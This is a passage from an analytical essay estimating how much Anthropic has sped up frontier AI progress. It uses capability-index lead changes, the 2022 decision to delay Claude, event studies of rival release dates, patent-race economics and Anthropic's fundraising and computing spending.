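| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 points | 10 | 12 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 point | 3 | At least 12 weeks |

The wait is closer to the right input for the model, but it is measured between release dates. If a rival had finished an equally good AI model and was still testing it, the wait would overstate the real gap in capability.

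Anthropic never led between September 2024 and June 2026. If only the leader counts, removing Anthropic would not have delayed the frontier during those 21 months. The delays from its separate periods in the lead also don't accumulate. When OpenAI's o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024, the frontier was where it would have been without Anthropic, because this estimate assumes that OpenAI learned nothing from Anthropic's work.

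Models usually lead the index only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the next longest, OpenAI's o1, led for just over three months. Companies hold the lead longer than models do, because they often overtake their own models. In Epoch's September table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI led for three spells of between six and seven months each. Google interrupted its lead twice, and Fable ended the third spell.

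For a future capability such as transformative AI, the expected delay from removing a lab is the chance that it would have got there first, multiplied by its average lead in that case. With a hypothetical 40 percent chance and a two-month lead, the expected delay is 0.8 months. This is much less than most of the figures in the first model, but it could grow quickly if one lab got far ahead of the others.

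Removing the leader could even speed up AI progress. Suppose OpenAI were three weeks behind Anthropic and took over all of its chips. OpenAI's computing power would rise by about 68 percent, based on figures for the end of 2025. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, applied here within one company, its progress would speed up by about 30 percent. It would catch up in about 10 weeks, and from then on the frontier would be further ahead than if Anthropic had kept operating. This is an extreme case, since one buyer probably wouldn't get all the chips, and chips aren't the only research input. Still, secrecy makes it more valuable to concentrate chips in one large lab, because separate labs have to repeat each other's unpublished experiments.

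### Measurement error in the index

The three-week lead is far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These ranges overlap almost completely, and an error of 3 points in one model's score corresponds to about 11 weeks of progress. OpenAI's model may well have been better, in which case Anthropic wasn't leading and the expected delay from removing it was zero.

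When two labs are nearly level, random errors in their scores can also add false lead changes to the count or hide real ones. The scores of old models can shift too. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table has it at 126. Globaia counts 12 lead changes between labs, compared with nine in the September table, but it may include more recent models.

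Converting a gap in points into a gap in time adds another error, even when the scores are accurate. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would instead be about seven months.

### Which model is closer to the truth

The two models differ mainly in how much they assume ideas leak between labs. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that a lot leaks, because most of their developers have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google and would be expected to lag by years if each lab had to discover everything for itself. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip most of the exploration that took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But the short lag doesn't prove that ideas leaked, because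 the labs start from the same published research and may reach the same results independently.

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how hard it is to tell copying from independent work. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025, Google released a reasoning version of Gemini a day later, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. Removing OpenAI would have delayed reasoning models by about four months at most if the other three were already working on the idea in mid-2024, but the delay could have been much longer if they started only after seeing o1. The release dates fit both possibilities, but internal records of when each project began and what its staff knew at the time would distinguish them.

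Under either model, a lab's computing power is a poor guide to what it contributes. Meta's lab had about 84 percent as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its best model in Epoch's September table was 7 points behind Fable, or about six months of progress at the usual rate. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also ahead of Meta's model. If results spread freely, Meta should have gotten much more out of its chips. The truth is probably in between, with general ideas spreading within months and much of the practical knowledge of how to train a good model staying inside the labs that have it.

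What would happen to the chips is easier to predict. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of theirs, so if Anthropic closed, Amazon, Google and its other suppliers would look for new customers. They would probably find them quickly:

- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise reports that even record spending isn't buying enough computing power to meet demand.
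- The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.
- Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considers a shortage of money unlikely to be the immediate limit on the frontier labs' growth, which suggests that rivals could pay for chips that came free.

Frontier labs already rent chips from companies that own rival labs. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI had been using, and part of a second data centre. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October.

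$r$ counts only the chips that other frontier developers would use, so it could be well below 1 even though the chips would keep running. If Anthropic's chips were spread among other users in proportion to the chips they already have, the other four labs would get about a third. With a 19 percent share and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the constant-input formula then gives a delay of 4.2 months. If the four labs outbid everybody else and got 90 percent, the delay would be 0.6 months. Rivals used to Nvidia or Google chips would also need time to adapt their software to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about half of Anthropic's capacity by electrical power at the end of 2025.

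Rivals might not use the chips for research, either. A high price for computing power is good evidence of demand for the chips, but that demand could come from serving customers. Anthropic's customers would need another supplier, and OpenAI and Google would need chips to serve them. About 40 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 paid for serving customers, so roughly that share of its chips would still be used for this. With demand growing so fast, some of the research chips might also go to serving customers, which would lower $r$ and lengthen the delay.

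Both models give fairly small estimates of past acceleration. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, against nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its share was well below today's for most of its history. If that share averaged 10 percent over the five years since its founding, the first model gives an acceleration of 1.6 months with an $r$ of 50 percent and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, and less than 7 months even with an $r$ of zero and a $\lambda$ of 1. If founding Anthropic brought today's systems forward by a year, much of that year must therefore have come from its effects on other companies, investors and the spread of ideas.

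## Measuring how rivals respond to its releases

The best-documented case of Anthropic influencing a rival involves a model that it didn't release.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first version of Claude. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), reports that Amodei kept testing it internally instead of releasing it, to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

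Amodei gave the same reason in a podcast interview that NDTV covered in February 2026. He said that releasing Claude early could have started an arms race and left too little time to build the systems safely. He thought that holding it back "probably" gave the world a few more months, and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He had sounded less certain in 2024, when he told Perrigo that the decision was likely right but "not totally clear-cut". The evidence for this motive is Amodei's own account, which is more believable because the decision was expensive.

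By waiting to release Claude, Anthropic could have delayed the race by about three months at most. Claude finished training about three months before ChatGPT came out, and a real launch would have needed some weeks of preparation. The estimate also assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. Anthropic, with 50 people, would have struggled to serve millions of users and might have offered Claude only to a few businesses, in which case the race might have started in November anyway.

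In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), members of the ChatGPT team describe how OpenAI decided when to launch it. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much stronger model already in development, or for a more polished product. John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it was important to get AI to people quickly.

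A 2023 Forbes article, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT in autumn 2022 in favour of tools for particular fields. According to the article, the company changed its mind in November, after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn a lot of attention to AI. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the public release as a last-ditch effort after early difficulties with the chatbot.

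None of these explanations mentions Anthropic. The claim that rivalry mattered comes from journalists. The Verge cites a New York Times report that some team members worried about competitors releasing their own chatbots first. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, names Anthropic as the competitor. These accounts depend on what insiders remember and choose to tell, while OpenAI's leaders have an obvious reason to say they wanted to give the public access rather than that they feared competition from former colleagues.

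The order of events shows that OpenAI did not get the idea for ChatGPT from Claude. The Verge traces ChatGPT back to WebGPT, an OpenAI project from December 2021, and OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, to almost no reaction. Anthropic could therefore have affected only when ChatGPT was released. The launch does look hurried, since Schulman made the final decision two weeks beforehand and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish.

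On the other hand, OpenAI's staff expected very little from the launch. Most guesses in an internal poll ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 users. The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2023), reported a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. These low expectations make it seem less likely that OpenAI rushed the launch to beat a rival, although the company's leaders may have had higher hopes than its staff, or may have wanted to be first for the company's reputation.

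Fear of Anthropic was probably one of several reasons OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023, ChatGPT would have arrived about 3.4 months later. Using an invented 30 percent chance that worry about Anthropic caused the earlier release, the expected speedup is roughly one month.

Amodei and his critics can both be right about this episode, because they compare what happened with different alternatives.

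| What happened, compared with | Effect on the date of the first hugely popular chatbot |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releasing Claude as soon as it was ready | Up to 3 months later |
| Anthropic never existing | Between 0 and 3.4 months earlier |

Both rows concern a product's release. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the model behind it, GPT-3.5, already existed, and GPT-4 had finished training that August, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The launch therefore did not bring forward the capabilities of either model, though it may have affected investment later.

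### Pressure without a release

ChatGPT's history suggests that a developer can put pressure on its rivals just by having a model that they know or suspect is good. Staff talk to friends at other companies, investors see demonstrations, and job candidates hear things in interviews. Amodei said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" in 2022.

This complicates the case for restraint as a signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down. Helen Toner co-wrote the paper while she was on OpenAI's board. It sorts these signals by when and how the sender bears the loss, and it gives the delay of Claude as an example of instalment costs, which come later. The paper argues that by waiting until another company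 had released something similar, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 could have reassured OpenAI only if OpenAI knew about it. Even then, OpenAI would have known that a rival could launch a chatbot at any time. It would have needed a reason to believe that Anthropic would keep waiting, and Anthropic had made no binding promise to do so. Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Anthropic cooperated in 2022 by waiting, but OpenAI did not, either because it didn't know about Claude or because it chose not to.

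Anthropic was much more public about holding back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland centre CPPPE, the company published a 244-page system card on 7 April but gave only selected technology partners access to the model because of its hacking abilities. Restricting access kept a dangerous tool from the public, but it did much less to reduce the pressure on competitors to catch up, because anyone at OpenAI or Google could read how good the model was.

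Rivals' releases can also slow a company down. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a system for scientific writing, and took it offline after it produced false research. The Verge reports that seeing other companies' bots fail made some people at OpenAI want to wait. A bad launch by Anthropic might make its competitors more careful, at least for a while.

### An event study of release dates

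With one episode this hard to interpret, it makes sense to look for a pattern across many releases. An event study compares what happened just after an event with the normal pattern. Applied to AI companies, it has four steps:

1. List every Anthropic release or announcement of a given kind in a fixed period, before looking at what followed.
2. Choose what counts as a response, such as OpenAI's next record on a capability index.
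3. Work out how long someone would normally wait for such a record, starting from a random day.
4. Compare the waits after Anthropic's releases with this normal wait.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the gaps between OpenAI's records last $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_k$ days, the average wait from a random day is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum d_i^2}{2\sum d_i}$$

If a rival's releases are evenly spaced, the average wait from a random day to its next release is half the gap. If the gaps vary, the average wait is more than half the average gap, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap. For example, with gaps of 20 and 80 days, four days out of five fall in the long gap, so the average wait is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 40 = 34$ days, not 25. If the rival's average wait after the developer's releases were 25 days, someone using 25 as the baseline would miss a response of 9 days.

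According to Epoch AI's September 2026 table of scores on its Capabilities Index, OpenAI set or shared a new high on six dates between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, a span of 259 days. The gaps between those dates averaged 52 days, and the average wait from a random day in that span to the next of those dates was about 27 days.

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI set or shared a new high |
|---|---|---|
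| Claude Opus 4.5 released | 24 November 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 released | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview announced | 7 April 2026 | 16 |
| Random day in the period | | 27 on average |

The three waits average 11 days, 16 days shorter than normal. If OpenAI's releases were unrelated to Anthropic's, three randomly chosen days would produce waits this short only about 5 percent of the time. However, this is much weaker evidence of a response than it first appears.

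The result depends mostly on the same-day match on 5 February. Without it, two random days would do as well as the remaining pair about 22 percent of the time. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so OpenAI must already have had its model ready. OpenAI may have picked the date to spoil Anthropic's launch, Anthropic may have done the same to OpenAI, or the timing may have been a coincidence. In the first case, OpenAI released its model earlier than it otherwise would have, but the difference could be one day or thirty.

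The table also breaks the first rule of the method, because it contains events that people remember. Anthropic released other models in those months, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and an unbiased study would include all of them. The results also depend on which date is used for each release. OpenAI could have responded to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April, when rumours began, or when customers got access.

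Anthropic has not yet released enough frontier models to measure reliably how its releases affect the timing of OpenAI's. If OpenAI sets a record every 52 days, the wait from a random day to its next record has a standard deviation of about 15 days. A study would need about 18 independent Anthropic releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10-day change in that wait, and about 70 to detect a 5-day change. By the time Anthropic has released that many frontier models, the industry will probably be very different.

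### How release dates mislead

Companies often release models at the same time without responding to each other. They buy new chips from the same suppliers in the same months, and they avoid launching during holidays. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models, and the best model for writing code changed four times, according to Willison's *LLM digest* (2025). In a month like that, almost any release comes soon after another company's.

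One way to check for such clustering is to measure the wait between releases in both directions. If the companies merely follow the same calendar, Anthropic's releases should come as soon after OpenAI's as OpenAI's come after Anthropic's. A response by OpenAI alone would shorten only the wait from an Anthropic release to the next OpenAI release. The check is imperfect because companies responding to each other could produce the same pattern as a shared calendar, but it does help distinguish a shared calendar from a one-way response.

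The baseline wait for the next release has to come from the same period, because releases have become much more frequent. In the interview transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the Anthropic co-founder says that new models used to appear about once a year and now appear every one to three months. With one release a year, the average wait from a random day is six months. Against that baseline, every release in 2025 would look like a rushed response to the one before.

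Yet a same-period baseline can hide the effect being studied. Mann attributes the faster releases to better post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of data. If competition from Anthropic also made OpenAI release more often throughout the year, the normal wait already includes that effect. An event study would then find nothing, even if Anthropic had sped up OpenAI considerably, because it measures only the extra pressure from a particular release. The constant pressure it misses may have the larger effect.

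A short wait before a rival's release also doesn't show whether the model after it will come earlier. For example, a rival might plan releases on days 52, 104 and 156, then move the first to day 36 after an Anthropic launch. If the other two keep their dates, the public gets one model 16 days early and the schedule is back to normal by day 104. If the rival's researchers also start on the next model sooner, all later dates move up by 16 days. Three such episodes within the 259 days would add up to 48 days, or nearly a fifth of the period.

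The dates from the Epoch table can't distinguish these two cases. OpenAI's next record came 56 days after the release that followed Opus 4.5, slightly longer than its average gap. That would fit a return to its normal schedule, but one gap is far too little evidence.

Evidence from inside the companies would be much better than release dates. If OpenAI's internal plan had set a release for January and the company moved it up to December two days after a competitor's launch, the difference between the two dates would be the launch's effect on the release. A company could show an outside researcher its old schedules once the models were public. Prediction markets are a weaker substitute. If a market's expected date for the next OpenAI model moved earlier in the hours after an Anthropic launch, that would at least show that traders saw a connection.

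### The "code red" and the contest over coding

Two episodes show how hard it is to tell which rival a developer is responding to. In early December 2025 Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI's next record came on 11 December, 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5, so it would be easy to attribute it to pressure from Anthropic.

Google is more likely than Anthropic to have prompted OpenAI's reaction. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, six days before Opus 4.5. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) reports that Altman told staff to prepare for "rough vibes" after the Gemini release. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index, which Opus 4.5 never did. Google also competes directly with ChatGPT for ordinary users, while Anthropic is weak in that market. Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) attributes the pressure on OpenAI to rivals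 in general catching up and to investors questioning the industry's spending on data centres. Anthropic may have added to the alarm, but OpenAI would very likely have reacted the same way without Opus 4.5.

Three years earlier, Google had called ChatGPT a "code red" threat. These two cases are the clearest examples of one AI company's release changing another's priorities, and Anthropic was not the main cause of either. They show that such effects are real, and make it more plausible that Anthropic has similar effects in the areas where it is strongest.

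Anthropic is strongest in coding. In late February 2025 it released a preview of Claude Code, which can read, edit and run files from a programmer's terminal (a window for typing commands). OpenAI released Codex CLI, a very similar tool, on 16 April, 51 days later. Google followed with Gemini CLI in June, about four months after Claude Code.

The resemblance between the products is better evidence of influence than the dates. Most AI companies were putting their models into chat windows and code editors, and a terminal was a less obvious choice. Three companies made that choice within four months, so the second and third had probably looked at the first. But OpenAI already knew that programmers would pay for AI. It had released its Codex coding model in 2021, and independent developers had built terminal assistants before Claude Code. OpenAI could have been developing its own tool for months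 before April.

By November 2025, according to Willison's newsletter, every AI lab treated coding performance as a top priority. Anthropic's success must have strengthened that priority by showing how much money there was in coding. Without Anthropic, the other labs would probably have reached the same conclusion somewhat later, from their own sales and their engineers' use of the tools. Nobody has published an estimate of how much later.

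Part of this response was effort redirected from other work. If OpenAI moves 200 engineers from video generation to coding, its coding products improve sooner and its video products later, while its total effort stays the same. An event study that looked only at coding would measure the faster progress there but not the delay in video. These two effects may not cancel out in determining when transformative AI arrives, because a better coding model also helps researchers build the next model.

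### What patent-race models predict

Economists have studied two similar questions for decades: whether a discovery comes sooner when another company joins the race to make it, and whether the existing companies then work harder. Two classic papers give the same answer to the first question but different answers to the second.

In both, several identical firms compete for one prize worth $V$, such as a patent, which goes entirely to the first firm to make a discovery. A firm that spends $x$ on research has a success rate $h(x)$, its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. This rate rises with spending, but each extra dollar eventually adds less. The firm's rivals together succeed at rate $a$, and $r$ is the interest rate.

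Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm pay for its research in advance. Its expected profit is

$$\frac{h(x)V}{r + h(x) + a} - x$$

Another competitor raises $a$, which lowers the firm's chance of winning but doesn't change what a given amount of research costs. Each firm therefore spends less. The new entrant's research more than makes up for these cuts, so the expected date of discovery still comes earlier.

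Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying as soon as anyone wins, so the expected profit becomes

$$\frac{h(x)V - x}{r + h(x) + a}$$

This profit, $W$, is the value of still being in the race. A firm's best level of spending, $x$, satisfies $h'(x)(V - W) = 1$, where $h'(x)$ is the extra rate of success from one more dollar and $V - W$ is how much more the firm gains by winning now than by staying in the race. A new competitor lowers $W$, which makes winning now matter more, so each firm spends more. The discovery comes earlier both because there is another firm and because the others spend more.

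An example with invented inputs shows how much the response matters. Three firms each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of making the discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1 percent, so the expected wait is $1/0.271$, or 3.69 years. The table extends the example by adding a fourth firm and varying how all of them respond.

| Firms | Each firm's chance per year | Chance that anyone succeeds per year | Expected wait | Months earlier than with three firms |
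|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27.1% | 3.69 years | |
| 4 | 7.6% | 27.1% | 3.69 years | 0 |
| 4 | 9% | 31.4% | 3.18 years | 6 |
| 4 | 10% | 34.4% | 2.91 years | 9 |
| 4 | 11% | 37.3% | 2.68 years | 12 |

If the fourth firm doesn't change how hard the others work, it brings the discovery forward by about 9 months. A small increase or decrease in every firm's effort changes that by about 3 months. For the fourth firm to make no difference, each firm's chance of making the discovery would have to fall by almost a quarter, to 7.6 percent.

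The 9 months are the fourth firm's direct contribution, which the earlier subtraction of researchers and chips is also meant to measure. Only the difference between 9 months and the figure after rivals respond is new. Adding the full 12 months to an estimate based on Anthropic's share of computing power would count Anthropic's work twice.

The example also assumes that the new firm's resources are new, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If the fourth firm takes people from one of the three, so that the old employer and the new firm each have a 6 percent chance per year, the expected wait falls only to 3.52 years, an acceleration of about 2 months. The firms' chances also may not be independent. If all the firms are trying the same method and it either works or doesn't, a fourth attempt adds little.

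The better of the two models for AI depends on how companies pay. AI companies have running costs, as in Lee and Wilde, such as salaries and chips rented by the month. They also pay for data centres and long rental contracts, which are closer to Loury's payment in advance. Neither model fits very well in another respect, because no single prize ends the AI race. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT after Claude or Gemini passed it, and a company in second place can still make billions.

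Later work allows for companies that keep overtaking one another. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation among British firms first rose with competition and then fell. They argue that closely matched firms innovate to escape competition, while firms far behind may give up because they expect too little reward from catching up. The leading AI labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which puts them in the first group. Another strong competitor therefore probably makes them work harder, though these models don't quantify the effect.

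### Speed and quality in a scientific race

*Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, measures how racing affects biologists' work. It uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Different teams often work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the attention. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure, so the time between those dates shows how long the team worked on it. The archive also contains objective measures of each structure's quality, including its resolution and how well it fits the data.

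Hill and Stein predicted how important each protein's structure would be from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. They compared projects by this prediction because popular proteins may also be harder to work on, which would make a comparison by number of competitors misleading. The more promising projects attracted more competitors, and the teams working on them finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

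Difficulty could still explain the lower quality, so the study adds a comparison group of structures from large publicly funded programmes, whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. If promising proteins were harder to work on, these scientists should do worse on them too. The link between promise and poor quality was much weaker in this group, which suggests that racing is the cause. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

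The launch of ChatGPT fits this result well. Most of the system existed by mid-November 2022, but according to The Verge, nobody had yet tested it for security weaknesses, and the team had two weeks to do so. A similar study of AI companies would record how long each company tested each model between the end of training and release, and how close its nearest rival was at the time. Pressure doesn't always shorten testing, since OpenAI spent about seven months testing GPT-4, including most of the period when the race supposedly began.

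A biologist who hurries saves time by doing less finishing and checking, and someone else may later spend that time repairing the work. If AI companies hurry in the same way, hurrying brings their releases forward by more than it speeds up the underlying research, and some of the time saved is later spent fixing models already in use.

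## Measuring its effect on investment

A company can release a model sooner by testing it less, but doing the research itself faster usually takes more people and chips, and somebody has to pay for them. The public record shows how much money Anthropic has raised. It doesn't show how much of that money would have gone into frontier AI anyway. An estimate has to separate three effects:

- Diverted money would have gone to another frontier lab if Anthropic hadn't taken it.
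- New money would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, for instance in government bonds or oil companies.
- Response money comes from rivals and chip suppliers who spend more because Anthropic is doing well.

Only new money and response money accelerate AI, because diverted money changes who does the research without changing the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field would spend $500 billion a year without Anthropic. Anthropic raises and spends $30 billion, of which $20 billion is diverted and $10 billion is new, and its rivals add $5 billion in response. Total spending is then $15 billion, or 3 percent, higher. Counting all $35 billion would give 7 percent, which is too high because it includes the diverted money.

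Anthropic spends its part of the new money on staff and chips that are already included in the earlier subtraction, so only the money that others spend in response adds to that estimate.

### From money to time

Suppose spending grows by a factor $g$ each year, and something raises it permanently by a fraction $x$. Because the growth is exponential, the higher path is the old path shifted earlier. Every later spending level arrives sooner by

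$$\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, which makes $g$ about 1.77. The computing power that developers use to train frontier models grows faster, about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table gives the acceleration at both rates and at a slower hypothetical rate.

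| Growth per year | 2% more spending | 5% more spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (invented) | 3.9 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| 77% (capital spending) | 1.8 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Fivefold (training compute) | 0.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

Fast growth shrinks this effect, just as it shortened the delay from removing a lab. If capabilities depend on training compute, and 5 percent more money buys 5 percent more compute, the bottom row applies.

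The formula assumes that progress is limited by spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some support for this. It studies the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given reliability, and derives from a model that the time horizon must grow in proportion to the growth of computing power. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, agents reach one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than they would if the simple trend continued. But the model assumes that better software alone cannot keep speeding up progress, and the paper describes its experimental evidence as limited. If good ideas or skilled researchers are scarcer than chips, extra money brings progress forward by less time than the table shows.

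The rise in spending also has to last to have its full effect. One year of extra spending doesn't raise the next year's budget, although the chips it paid for keep working. Even a permanent rise takes time to have its full effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that capabilities accumulate at a pace that doubles only when research compute quadruples, and that computing power doubles every six months. In that model, a permanent 5 percent rise eventually brings progress forward by 1.8 weeks, as the formula predicts, but a milestone that was a year away when the rise began comes only about 0.9 weeks sooner. Extra spending shortly before transformative AI therefore accelerates it by less than the formula implies.

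The remaining assumption is that buyers can get more chips and power at the same price, which is doubtful in 2026.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic raised almost four times as much in September 2025 as in March, and each later round in the table is roughly twice the size of the one before.

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
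| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

The March 2025 figures come from NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*, and the next three rows come from Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). The last row combines Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) with a private sale to seven technology companies. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that the IPO raised $93.5 billion, of which about $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders.

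Adding up such announcements can count the same money twice. Verdict's *Anthropic raises $65bn in Series H round, reaching $965bn valuation* reports that the May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. The February round also included part of an earlier commitment from Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic raises $30bn in Series G funding, catapulting valuation to $380 billion* (2026).

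Anthropic also hasn't spent most of the money yet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The unspent money hasn't paid for any model training, though it does help persuade suppliers to sign long contracts.

Anthropic's spending on computing power is a better guide. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts it at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. It will soon be far higher. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The eventual total is uncertain. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* cites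 an October New York Times tally of up to $807 billion and adds that some agreements are conditional.

The next table compares these amounts with the four technology companies' capital spending and converts them into time, assuming 77 percent growth. It leaves out any response by rivals. The 30 percent share of new money is invented.

| Period | Anthropic's computing costs | If all of it is new money | If 30% is new money |
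|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | 1.7 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Year from October 2026 | $70.7 billion | 9.4 weeks | 2.7 weeks |

With fivefold growth, the figures in the bottom row fall to 3.3 weeks and 1 week. The comparison is rough because Anthropic mostly pays rent while the four companies pay for buildings and chips, and because the bottom row applies the companies' 2026 budget to a period mostly in 2027.

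The choice of total matters even more, as it did for Anthropic's share of computing power. If only a third of the $725 billion served frontier AI, the estimate would rise from 2.7 weeks to about 8. But spending within that narrower total is probably growing faster, which would lower the estimate.

The direct effect of Anthropic's own spending before 2026 looks small almost however it is measured. As late as December 2025, its president, Daniela Amodei, said the company was comparatively "a minor player" in computing power (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). By then, OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion.

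### Where the money would have gone

The share of new money is the hardest input to estimate, and it probably differs between investors. A venture fund that has promised its backers that it will invest in AI companies would likely have put the money into OpenAI or another lab. A sovereign wealth fund has many more alternatives. Buyers in the IPO had few direct substitutes, since OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027. They might have bought Nvidia or Alphabet shares from other investors, which would have given those companies no new cash. This suggests the IPO brought in a larger share of new money than the private rounds did.

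OpenAI's fundraising offers some evidence of diversion. In the autumn it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to press reports that Peterson cites. Nairametrics reports that by 7 November it had secured $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors may have been saving their money for Anthropic, but OpenAI's weaker results could also explain the shortfall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. It also says that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times larger in the latest quarter, though accounting differences limit that comparison.

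The IPO also offers a more direct way to measure diversion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, so many of them got less than they wanted. A researcher with access to their records could see what they did with the leftover money. The more of it that went into other frontier labs rather than back into bonds, the higher the diversion. Existing backers had priority, so the disappointed investors aren't a random sample, but this would still be much better than guessing.

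### Investors who are also rivals and suppliers

Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.7 percent. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes how these two and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power, compete with it and resell Claude. The November private sale raised $26 billion from seven buyers, all of which supply technology to the industry: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

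Google's investment in Anthropic may not have taken money away from its own Gemini models, because Google can borrow or sell shares when it wants to spend more on Gemini. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which also suggests that these companies don't work from a fixed budget for frontier AI.

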